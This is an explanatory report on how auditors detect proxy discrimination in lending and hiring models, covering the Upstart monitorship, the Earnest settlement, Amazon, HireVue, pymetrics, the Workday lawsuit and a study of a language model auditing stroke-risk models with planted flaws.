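The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first lawsuit against the rule in May, five months before the one that Rouzer reports. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the two sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB has told Congress it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

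The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage borrowers, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulations, but Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide such claims without them. State laws also still apply. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the rule to matter most for credit not secured on a home, such as personal loans, credit cards and many car loans. The two best-documented audits, of Upstart and Earnest, both cover this kind of lending.

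### Upstart and the two colleges

Upstart runs a lending platform, with most of the money supplied by banks and investors. Its model uses hundreds of facts about an applicant, including education, to predict whether the borrower will default or repay early.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, a report comparing Upstart's loan quotes for applicants who were identical except for their college. The applicant from Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,499 more than the one from New York University (NYU).

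This is evidence of kind (c). It is good evidence that the college affected the price, but weaker evidence about Black borrowers in general, because one pair of quotes can't establish an average effect. It also doesn't show why the price changed. Upstart had been grouping colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students, so an applicant's price could depend partly on other people's test scores. Upstart disputed the report's findings.

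Upstart changed how its model treats colleges before any outside testing began, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It grouped colleges by their graduates' average income and adjusted the figures for "minority-serving institutions", which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Upstart now compares each college's graduate income with the average for colleges of the same type, minority-serving or not.

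Suppose graduates earn $45,000 on average across the minority-serving colleges and $60,000 across the others. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $54,000 is 20% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $72,000. This removes the average gap between the two groups. However, a college where 60% of students are Hispanic falls below the 80% threshold and gets no adjustment, although it would easily count as a Hispanic-Serving Institution under the federal definition.

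In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax worked with two firms of statistical and machine-learning experts. It could retrain Upstart's model and compare many versions of it, whereas Tan and colleagues had audited Lending Club from a table of past loans.

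### How the monitor looked for proxies

Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, looked for "close proxies", inputs that help the model solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. In 2021 it found that no individual input seemed likely to be a close proxy for race or national origin. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes similar tests for sex and age.

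The monitor first tested whether models could use Upstart's inputs to predict a borrower's sex, or whether the borrower was at least 62. It calls this "surrogate modeling", although the models did not imitate Upstart's scores. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a group that a model finds with the share of the people it places in that group who belong there. A perfect score is 1.

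| Model | F1 for sex | F1 for age 62 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing without Upstart's inputs | 0.649 | 0.062 |
| Logistic regression with all inputs | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Random forest with all inputs | 0.694 | 0.538 |

The inputs clearly predicted age. For sex, the monitor considered the improvement over guessing too small to matter in practice. That is debatable, because the regression closed more than a quarter of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

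Next, the monitor ranked each input by its *information value*, which is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{IV} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the group with value $i$ of the input and $b_i$ is the share of everyone else with that value. The monitor examined an input further if its information value exceeded 0.3. No input reached this level for sex, but several did for age.

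The ten postcodes from the earlier example would fail this test badly. If 40% of minority applicants and 2.5% of other applicants live there, the information value is about 1.2. But the measure can miss an input that affects few people. If 0.5% of Black applicants and 0.01% of others attended a particular college, attendance is fifty times as common among Black applicants, yet a yes-or-no input for that college has an information value of only 0.02.

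The monitor then tested whether the inputs that revealed age were useful for any other reason. It retrained Upstart's model only on borrowers under 62, with and without these inputs, and did the same for borrowers aged 62 or over. An input that was useful only for telling the two groups apart should make no difference within either one. Removing the inputs made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for age.

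This small effect within one group rules out "solely" but does little to rule out "largely". Borrowers under 62 also vary in age, so an unconventional input such as graduation year could help within that group by distinguishing 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds. The monitor still saw some risk in such inputs, and Upstart agreed to cap them sooner, so that the model treats everyone beyond a certain point alike.

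The monitor said its tests could not rule out proxies, because they examined inputs one at a time and did not look for combinations that Upstart's model might form internally. Datta and colleagues' method checks for such combinations.

### What this means for the 2020 test

The monitor's findings neither confirm nor refute the Howard and NYU result, because the monitor took no position on the 2020 test and examined a model that Upstart had already changed.

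The two also addressed different questions. If colleges' average test scores help predict default both among white borrowers and among Black borrowers, the scores would not be a close proxy for race under the monitor's definition, but using them could still raise the price for a Howard graduate. The natural follow-up would be to request quotes from each new version of the model for the same two applicants and for many more pairs.

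### Fewer approvals for Black applicants

The monitor also compared approval rates, using the *adverse impact ratio*:

$$\mathrm{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the protected group}}{\text{approval rate of the comparison group}}$$

If a lender approves 44% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.88. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity worth investigating. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters examined between early 2021 and early 2022, while the ratios for women and Hispanic applicants stayed above it. Differences in interest rates were too small to reach the monitor's threshold.

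Such a ratio does not show that the model treats equally creditworthy people differently. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of it might have a fairer substitute. The monitor also had to use estimates of applicants' race, and Xin and colleagues found that such estimates can distort these comparisons. In the monitor's experience, many credit models show a disparity of this size for at least one group.

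A low ratio did, however, oblige the monitor to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, another model that would meet the same business need with smaller disparities. It trained many versions of Upstart's core model, leaving out different inputs and changing the training settings. Two of them stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
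| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to predict default alone | About the same | Lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had replaced its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions instead.

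### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for how much accuracy an alternative model could lose, but accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. The disagreement began with how Upstart tests its models. It divides past borrowers into several parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. The average error depends somewhat on which borrowers are in which fold.

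The monitor calculated that the average for Upstart's model was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It reasoned that Upstart was already willing to use a model whose performance might vary this much, so an alternative within the same range should also be good enough. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly on each fold. An invented example shows how both could be right:

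| Fold | Error of current model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,016 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The alternative model is worse on every fold, and the standard error of the average difference is only 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard error of the current model's own average is 7.1 points, so the alternative passes under the monitor's method even though it fails under Upstart's.

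Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same borrowers, so chance differences between samples cancel out. But neither this method nor the monitor's range measures whether a real difference is large enough to matter to the business. The range shrinks when a lender tests on more folds, although five extra points of error still cost the business the same amount. Using at least 15 folds, as Upstart does, would have cut the range from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just have passed.

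The monitor therefore looked for evidence of how the extra error would matter in practice. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the years used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may disappear once a model is in use. But the test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data, including those 2019 loans, to choose which inputs to remove.

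The profit figures favour Upstart, since a 3.6% fall in expected profit is a real cost to a bank, and Upstart argued that it depends on lenders and investors who care greatly about accuracy. But the calculation assumes that the current model's predictions are correct. A separate check found that the current model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults, with Model 4 closest to the actual figure. Nobody knows how well the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid, so the fairer models might have cost less than estimated.

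Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim. Upstart also proposed a special programme offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy organisations declined to collaborate on it.

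The 2026 rule weakened the monitor's legal position. The monitor had relied partly on the official commentary to Regulation B, under which a practice could be illegal if a less discriminatory one would reasonably serve the same need as well. The rule deleted the effects test from that commentary. BLDS, one of the monitor's expert firms, is a plaintiff in the first lawsuit challenging the rule, and the Legal Defense Fund, which also took part in the monitorship, represents the plaintiffs in the second.

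### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

Earnest, a student lender, also judged applicants partly by their colleges, but its early model was readable. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement, describes the model for refinancing student loans as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. One input was the *cohort default rate*, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted, even if the applicant had never missed a payment.

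The Attorney General alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million. It had stopped using the input in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, which bars Earnest from using it again.

The evidence in this case comes from reading the scorecard and company documents (d) and comparing results across groups (e). The settlement gives no figures for the disparity and does not establish whether the default rate predicted repayment once the other inputs were known. It is therefore good evidence that Earnest used a suspect input, but weaker evidence of how much harm the input did. Anyone at Earnest with access to the scorecard could have found the input without a surrogate model. According to the Attorney General,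 Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

An input removed from one model can still influence a later model trained to copy the first model's decisions, because the later model can learn the faults in those decisions through other inputs. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a newer model, for original student loans, at least partly to reproduce its past refinancing decisions. The settlement does not show whether the college default rate influenced the newer model in this way.

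Earnest's old decisions also reflected its employees' judgment. Until 2018, employees could override the model's recommendations on approval and price, and had no written policy for when to do so. For example, an employee might offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. An auditor who fitted a surrogate to the final decisions would have extracted a mixture of the scorecard and the employees' habits, and might have blamed the model for both.

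Until June 2023, Earnest also used a rule that automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). The Attorney General alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin, and the settlement bans it too.

### Wrong reasons for refusals

Earnest's refusal letters sometimes gave the wrong reasons, according to the Attorney General. Employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that affected the score. If the true reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but couldn't see how the lending model had reached its result.

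A surrogate can make similar mistakes even when it predicts scores well. Suppose a network deducts 60 points for high credit-card balances, but only from the quarter of applicants with a short credit history. A surrogate without pair terms averages this effect and deducts about 15 points from everyone with high balances. If both models also deduct 30 points for a missed payment, the surrogate would wrongly give the missed payment as the main reason for a low score when an applicant has high balances and a short history. For an applicant with high balances and a long history, it would list the balances as a reason even though the network deducted nothing for them.

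The American credit bureau Equifax has claimed that reasons taken from a logistic regression surrogate were wrong for 95% of consumers. Equifax has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a rival method, a neural network designed to let lenders take the reasons directly from it.

The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as wrong. If a letter gives four reasons and the surrogate has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, about 94% of applicants will receive at least one wrong reason, but only about 6% will receive four. The correct reasons can themselves depend on which applicant is used for comparison. Someone with average card balances loses no points for them compared with the average applicant, but may lose many compared with the best possible applicant.

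The general warning is still sound, because fidelity is an average over many people, while each refused applicant is entitled to accurate reasons. The Earnest settlement addresses this by requiring methods to ensure that the company uses interpretable models for lending decisions and can check the accuracy of every reason in every letter.

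## Hiring models: résumé screeners and video interviews

Employers in the United States generally do not have to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected, whereas lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. Candidates may not know that software scored them. Public knowledge of faults in hiring models therefore comes mostly from leaks, journalists' experiments, lawsuits and audits that vendors paid for, and the two most famous cases are the worst documented.

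### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on accounts from five anonymous people. From 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to help rate candidates from one to five stars. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

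By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring models did not rate candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills most applicants shared, such as common programming languages.

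Dastin does not report how the staff noticed the problem. The detail about particular words suggests that somebody read the weights (d), or changed a word and checked whether the rating changed (c). They may have compared men's and women's ratings first. Nothing in the article suggests that they used a surrogate model.

The article attributes the bias to training on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, but that imbalance alone can't explain it. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and the company had hired 10% of each. The data would give a model trained to predict who got hired no basis for penalising the word "women's", however few women applied. If the company had instead hired only 6% of the women, and the word appeared on all their résumés and no others, the model would give it a weight of about −0.55 in log-odds.

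A penalty on words typical of women could also arise without unequal hiring. The team wanted software that could search the web for promising people. If it trained the models to pick out, from all the résumés online, those like the ones Amazon usually received, words typical of women would count against a candidate because they were rarer in the résumés Amazon received. Unequal hiring and this training method need different fixes, and the public record doesn't show which one caused the penalty at Amazon.

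Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources warned that the models could still discriminate in other ways, and the 50,000 available terms offered many. No outsider tested the edited models. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the gender bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with almost random results.

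The same sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The two accounts are almost compatible, and neither includes how many women missed out on a job because of a low rating.

### Jared and high-school lacrosse

In 2018 the news site Quartz reported on a résumé-screening algorithm. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), the algorithm had identified the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two factors most indicative of job performance. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* gives a similar account and interprets the pattern as a preference for affluent white candidates.

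The vendor remains anonymous, it is unclear who did the audit, and no audit report seems to be public. The auditor apparently extracted a ranking of factors. This ranking is evidence of kind (d) if it came from the screener's weights, and of kind (b) if it came from a separate analysis of the same employees, in which case the screener itself may have worked differently.

A small sample could produce such a ranking by luck. Suppose a vendor trains a model on 100 employees, 20 of whom are top performers, and three of the 100 are called Jared. If names have nothing to do with performance, the chance that all three are top performers is

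$$\frac{20}{100}\times\frac{19}{99}\times\frac{18}{98} \approx 0.7\%$$

Résumés are full of names, schools and hobbies. If 1,000 such details each appear on three of the résumés, about seven will by chance appear only on those of top performers, and a model that searches for predictors of performance will select them.

Lacrosse could instead be a proxy. If managers gave better ratings to people from backgrounds like their own, a sport played at expensive schools would predict those ratings in any sample. Refitting the model on other employees would help separate the two explanations, since a name that predicted ratings by chance would drop out while a proxy would remain. Nobody has published such a test. There is also no public confirmation that the vendor corrected the screener, so the case is a memorable example of a shortcut but poor evidence of how often audits find one.

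### Changing the glasses and the background

The best public test of a hiring product by outsiders is a 2021 investigation of Retorio by journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster. Retorio analyses video interviews and scores candidates on five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the journalists filmed an actress with various changes to her appearance. The software scored her as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Changing the background, such as by adding a bookshelf, also changed candidates' scores.

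This evidence, of kind (c), is stronger for the background than for the glasses. An editor can put a new background behind the same recording, but an actress who puts on glasses and records again will never give exactly the same performance. A tester should therefore record several takes with nothing changed and measure how much the score varies between them. Tests that swap the name on a résumé, which researchers now also run on language models, avoid this problem.

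The headscarf improved one score, but this is still a flaw, because a garment that often indicates religion should not affect a personality score in either direction. The test did not establish how much employers relied on the scores, so it can't show that anyone was turned down for a job because they wore glasses.

Retorio responded by comparing its software with a normal job interview. Human interviewers also respond to appearance, and they discriminate. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. But employers have little reason to prefer software that reproduces interviewers' habits, and Retorio offered no correction in its reply.

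### HireVue and facial analysis

HireVue, a larger vendor of video interviews, did stop analysing candidates' facial expressions, which it used to assess along with their speech. It announced the change on 12 January 2021, but SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change itself to March 2020. A year before the announcement, the privacy advocacy group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

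HireVue's chief data scientist explained the decision in Zuloaga (2021), *Industry leadership*. The company's research found that for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment, and added little once the model had analysed the candidate's words. HireVue did not admit to bias. Its research compared how well inputs predicted performance, which doesn't show whether the facial inputs acted as proxies for race or disability while they were in use.

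HireVue itself confirmed the change. Zuloaga wrote that the company had removed visual analysis from its new models but gave no date by which customers' existing models would stop using it.

On the same day, HireVue published an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit did not lead to the removal of facial analysis, which Zuloaga describes as a separate decision. It covered one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA interviewed employees, customers, candidates and others with a stake in the system, but did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue said it had not restricted ORCAA's access.

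Interviewing people can identify their concerns about a model, but someone still has to test it. One concern is accent, which can act as a proxy for national origin when software scores speech. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that HireVue was still studying how accents related to scores at the time of the audit. HireVue therefore passed the audit before anyone had settled one of the most important questions about proxies in its product.

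### What the pymetrics auditors could see

The audit of pymetrics was much more thorough. The start-up's software recommends candidates based on how they play 12 short games. A client's best employees in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, play the games first, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of other players. The model's inputs are 64 measurements of how a person played.

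Pymetrics promised that its models would satisfy the *four-fifths rule* in federal guidelines on employee selection. The rule uses the same kind of ratio as Upstart's monitor, but it divides the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's and requires a result of at least 0.8. Before deploying a model, the company tests it on more than 10,000 past players who have disclosed their sex and race. If the model fails, a data scientist searches for another set of measurements that passes.

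*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University checked this promise in summer 2020. They had the source code, internal documents and eight of the files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models, one with its full data. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. They did not need a surrogate, because they could read the code and the models were interpretable, so this is evidence of kind (d), supplemented by pass rates across groups.

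Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which arrived in full before the auditors delivered their findings. Wilson posted the contract and budget on a page called *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement not to work for the company's competitors. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results. The auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), though they removed its section on model training from the public version at the company's request.

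The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not train models on race, sex or obvious proxies such as postcodes. The auditors also made up the kind of misleading employee data that a client might submit to get a biased model, but no biased model got past the checks. They found that the software allowed a data scientist to upload an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

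Some of the results suggest that the games could supply proxies for sex. On one statistical test, 30 of the 64 measurements had significantly different distributions for men and women, and on another, 19 did. In samples of thousands, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so these counts show that the measurements contain some information about sex but not how much. The auditors were checking whether the way pymetrics filled in missing measurements would distort its fairness tests, rather than looking for proxies. They found no substantial distortion.

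The safeguards on payment seem sound, but the audit's scope, which the two sides agreed on beforehand, is the more serious limit. The auditors accepted the four-fifths rule and did not examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work, which an audit for shortcuts would need to do. Passing the four-fifths rule is not evidence that the games predict performance, because an employer who picked candidates by lottery would pass it easily.

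The model that the auditors tested in detail satisfied the rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile. That range includes pymetrics's usual cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles, but not the 90th, which an employer who interviews only the top tenth would use. The auditors found no failure for pymetrics to correct. They confirmed that one process worked as described in 2020, assuming that the company had shown them the real code, and a live demonstration supported that assumption.

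### Why so little is public

Few vendors have agreed to anything similar. The Markup found in 2021 that nondisclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said companies' lawyers often turned her down because an audit might find a problem the company could not fix, and it could then no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. Auditors who test a system without the company's permission may break computer-access laws.

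New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools there to get a yearly independent audit and publish a summary of the results. The summary compares selection rates or scores across groups defined by sex and race, but it does not have to cover what the model relies on.

An invented example shows how much that leaves out. Two résumé screeners each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women:

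| Group | Applicants | Screener A selects | Screener B selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Women with "women's" on their résumé | 100 | 34 | 0 |
| Other women | 400 | 136 | 170 |
| All women | 500 | 170 | 170 |
| Women's selection rate divided by men's | | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The published figures for sex would be identical for both screeners, and both satisfy the four-fifths rule. But B has rejected every woman whose résumé contains the word "women's", which Amazon's models penalised. Anyone with query access could test that word in minutes.

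Combining figures for several jobs can also hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a tool selects 60% of 400 Black applicants for warehouse jobs but only 20% of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, while it selects 50% of white applicants for both. Overall, it selects 52% of Black applicants, slightly above the rate for white applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

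Employers may also use several tools in sequence, and Brookings warns that small biases could accumulate. If each of three tools has a selection-rate ratio of 0.9, all three pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73.

The auditor may also depend heavily on the company. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*, the auditing firm BABL AI gives an opinion on assertions that HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, made about its own bias testing. HackerRank was responsible for making sure the testing met the criteria. BABL AI took no position on whether the law covers the system.

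Violations of the law can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised its enforcement.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can give outsiders access that a vendor would not volunteer. The largest one over hiring software concerns Workday, whose recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, the plaintiffs argue, among other things, that some rejections arrived within hours and that Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed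 on Mobley's résumé, could have served as a proxy for race.

The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias much as Amazon's models did. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim over age, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court also kept California-law claims in the case (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

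Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's reasons, based on the filings. The plaintiffs are challenging three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages.

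Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection weaker evidence that the software was responsible. But the comparison can't show that the software had no effect, because it includes only people who did not get the jobs. A better test would use all applicants and compare how the gap between groups changed at each employer after it switched a feature on.

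With access to the features, an expert could test this more directly by replacing Morehouse with a similar college on otherwise identical applications and seeing whether the scores changed. Even if they did, the plaintiffs would still have to show that employers acted on the scores.

The hearing on both November filings and the class request is set for 9 March 2027. If the case continues as a group action, the plaintiffs will have more reason and more money to examine the models. The public may still learn little, because courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential and many cases settle.

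Other disputes may produce similar demands. In *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, Konkel (2026) discusses an incident involving Thalamus Cortex, a platform used to select doctors for residency training. Konkel warns companies that use such tools without understanding them to expect data requests as well as discrimination claims.

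## How often audits find a planted flaw

In real cases, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. If an expert swapped one college for another on job applications scored by Workday's software and the scores did not change, nobody could be sure whether the software was sound or the test was too weak. Counting public cases doesn't give a success rate either, because a case usually becomes public only after someone has found a fault.

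Researchers put defects called *planted flaws* into models on purpose, then give the models to an auditor who doesn't know where the defects are. They also do this with language models. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed models in which the auditor finds the flaw. A *false alarm* is a report of a problem that the model does not have. Both matter because an auditor who reported every possible problem in every model would find all the planted flaws but also raise false alarms.

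### Thirty-two models of stroke patients

In November 2026 Liu and Yang tested an audit that relied on queries alone. They used public records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. From 25 facts about each patient they trained models to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they built a logistic regression, an additive model with some pair terms, a set of gradient-boosted trees (many small trees whose predictions add up) and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, with one flaw in each copy:

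| Planted flaw | Change in log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A group scored too low | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| A reversed risk factor | The factor's effect changes sign | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death |
| An implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off | Risk jumps above the age of 69 |

To reverse a factor, they replaced the model's log-odds $f(x)$ with

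$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the factor at its reference value, for example not drowsy. If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds, the formula subtracts 1.6 and leaves an effect of −0.8.

Most of these flaws were large. About 21.5% of the patients who joined later in the trial died within six months. For a patient with that risk, subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds of death lowers the risk to about 9%.

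The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent invented patient records to the audited model and returned the predictions, but it had no access to weights, files or real patient records. Its task was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically took about 16 minutes. A program checked the answers against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first session.

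### A faithful surrogate with 128 terms

The language model's surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.976 on the later patients, compared with 0.959 for additive surrogates that the researchers fitted in a standard way. Fidelity varied with the kind of model, and so did the number of problems reported:

| Audited model | Mean R-squared | Average error in log-odds | Problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
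| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.5 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.990 | 0.085 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 | 4.1 |

The neural networks were the hardest models to describe, though Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be. An error of 0.27 is enough to turn a predicted risk of 21.5% into 26%.

The surrogates were also very long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the researchers' own. About 25 of the 128 multiplied two inputs together. Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could take in such a surrogate at a glance, and they did not test whether a person could find the flaw by reading it. The language model could change inputs and observe the predictions (c) as well as examine its surrogate (a), and the results do not separate the effects of the two. Its hit rate therefore measures the whole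 audit and is poor evidence of how much extraction contributed.

### 69 hits in 72 audits

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models (96%) and listed it first in 68. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%.

One of the flaws it found was in a boosted-tree model in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of unconsciousness. The reversal changed the predictions for only 1% of the patients in the training records. A surrogate fitted to past records would have had few such cases to learn from, but an auditor who can invent patients can include as many unconscious ones as needed.

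All three misses came from one logistic regression, in which visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. This flaw was the smallest, changing affected patients' log-odds by 0.58 on average, which is still enough to lower a risk of 21.5% to 13%. The language model found a flaw of 0.63 in another model, and the remaining 22 flaws averaged at least 1.0 each. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about smaller flaws.

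Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional script to look for the planted flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of ten factors that doctors have established as raising or lowering risk. The language model had to supply that medical knowledge itself, but its instructions asked for exactly these three kinds of flaw and prescribed a format for each. Neither result shows how often an auditor would find a kind of flaw that nobody had named, such as a sepsis model's dependence on antibiotic orders.

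### Why clean models drew more reports

The language model reported 1,132 problems in its 96 audits. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the audited models. Of those, 60% failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or group had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to lower risk on average.

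Of the 655 failed reports, 412 described something real but small. Nearly all of these were steps in the boosted trees and the additive models, whose curves consist of small steps anyway. The median step was 0.15, which would raise a risk from 21.5% to 24%. Another 79 reports were true of some patients but not on average. Liu and Yang found nothing in the model that matched the other 164, which made up 15% of all the reports they could check. Some of these may still have been true of the one kind of patient that the language model had made up for its test.

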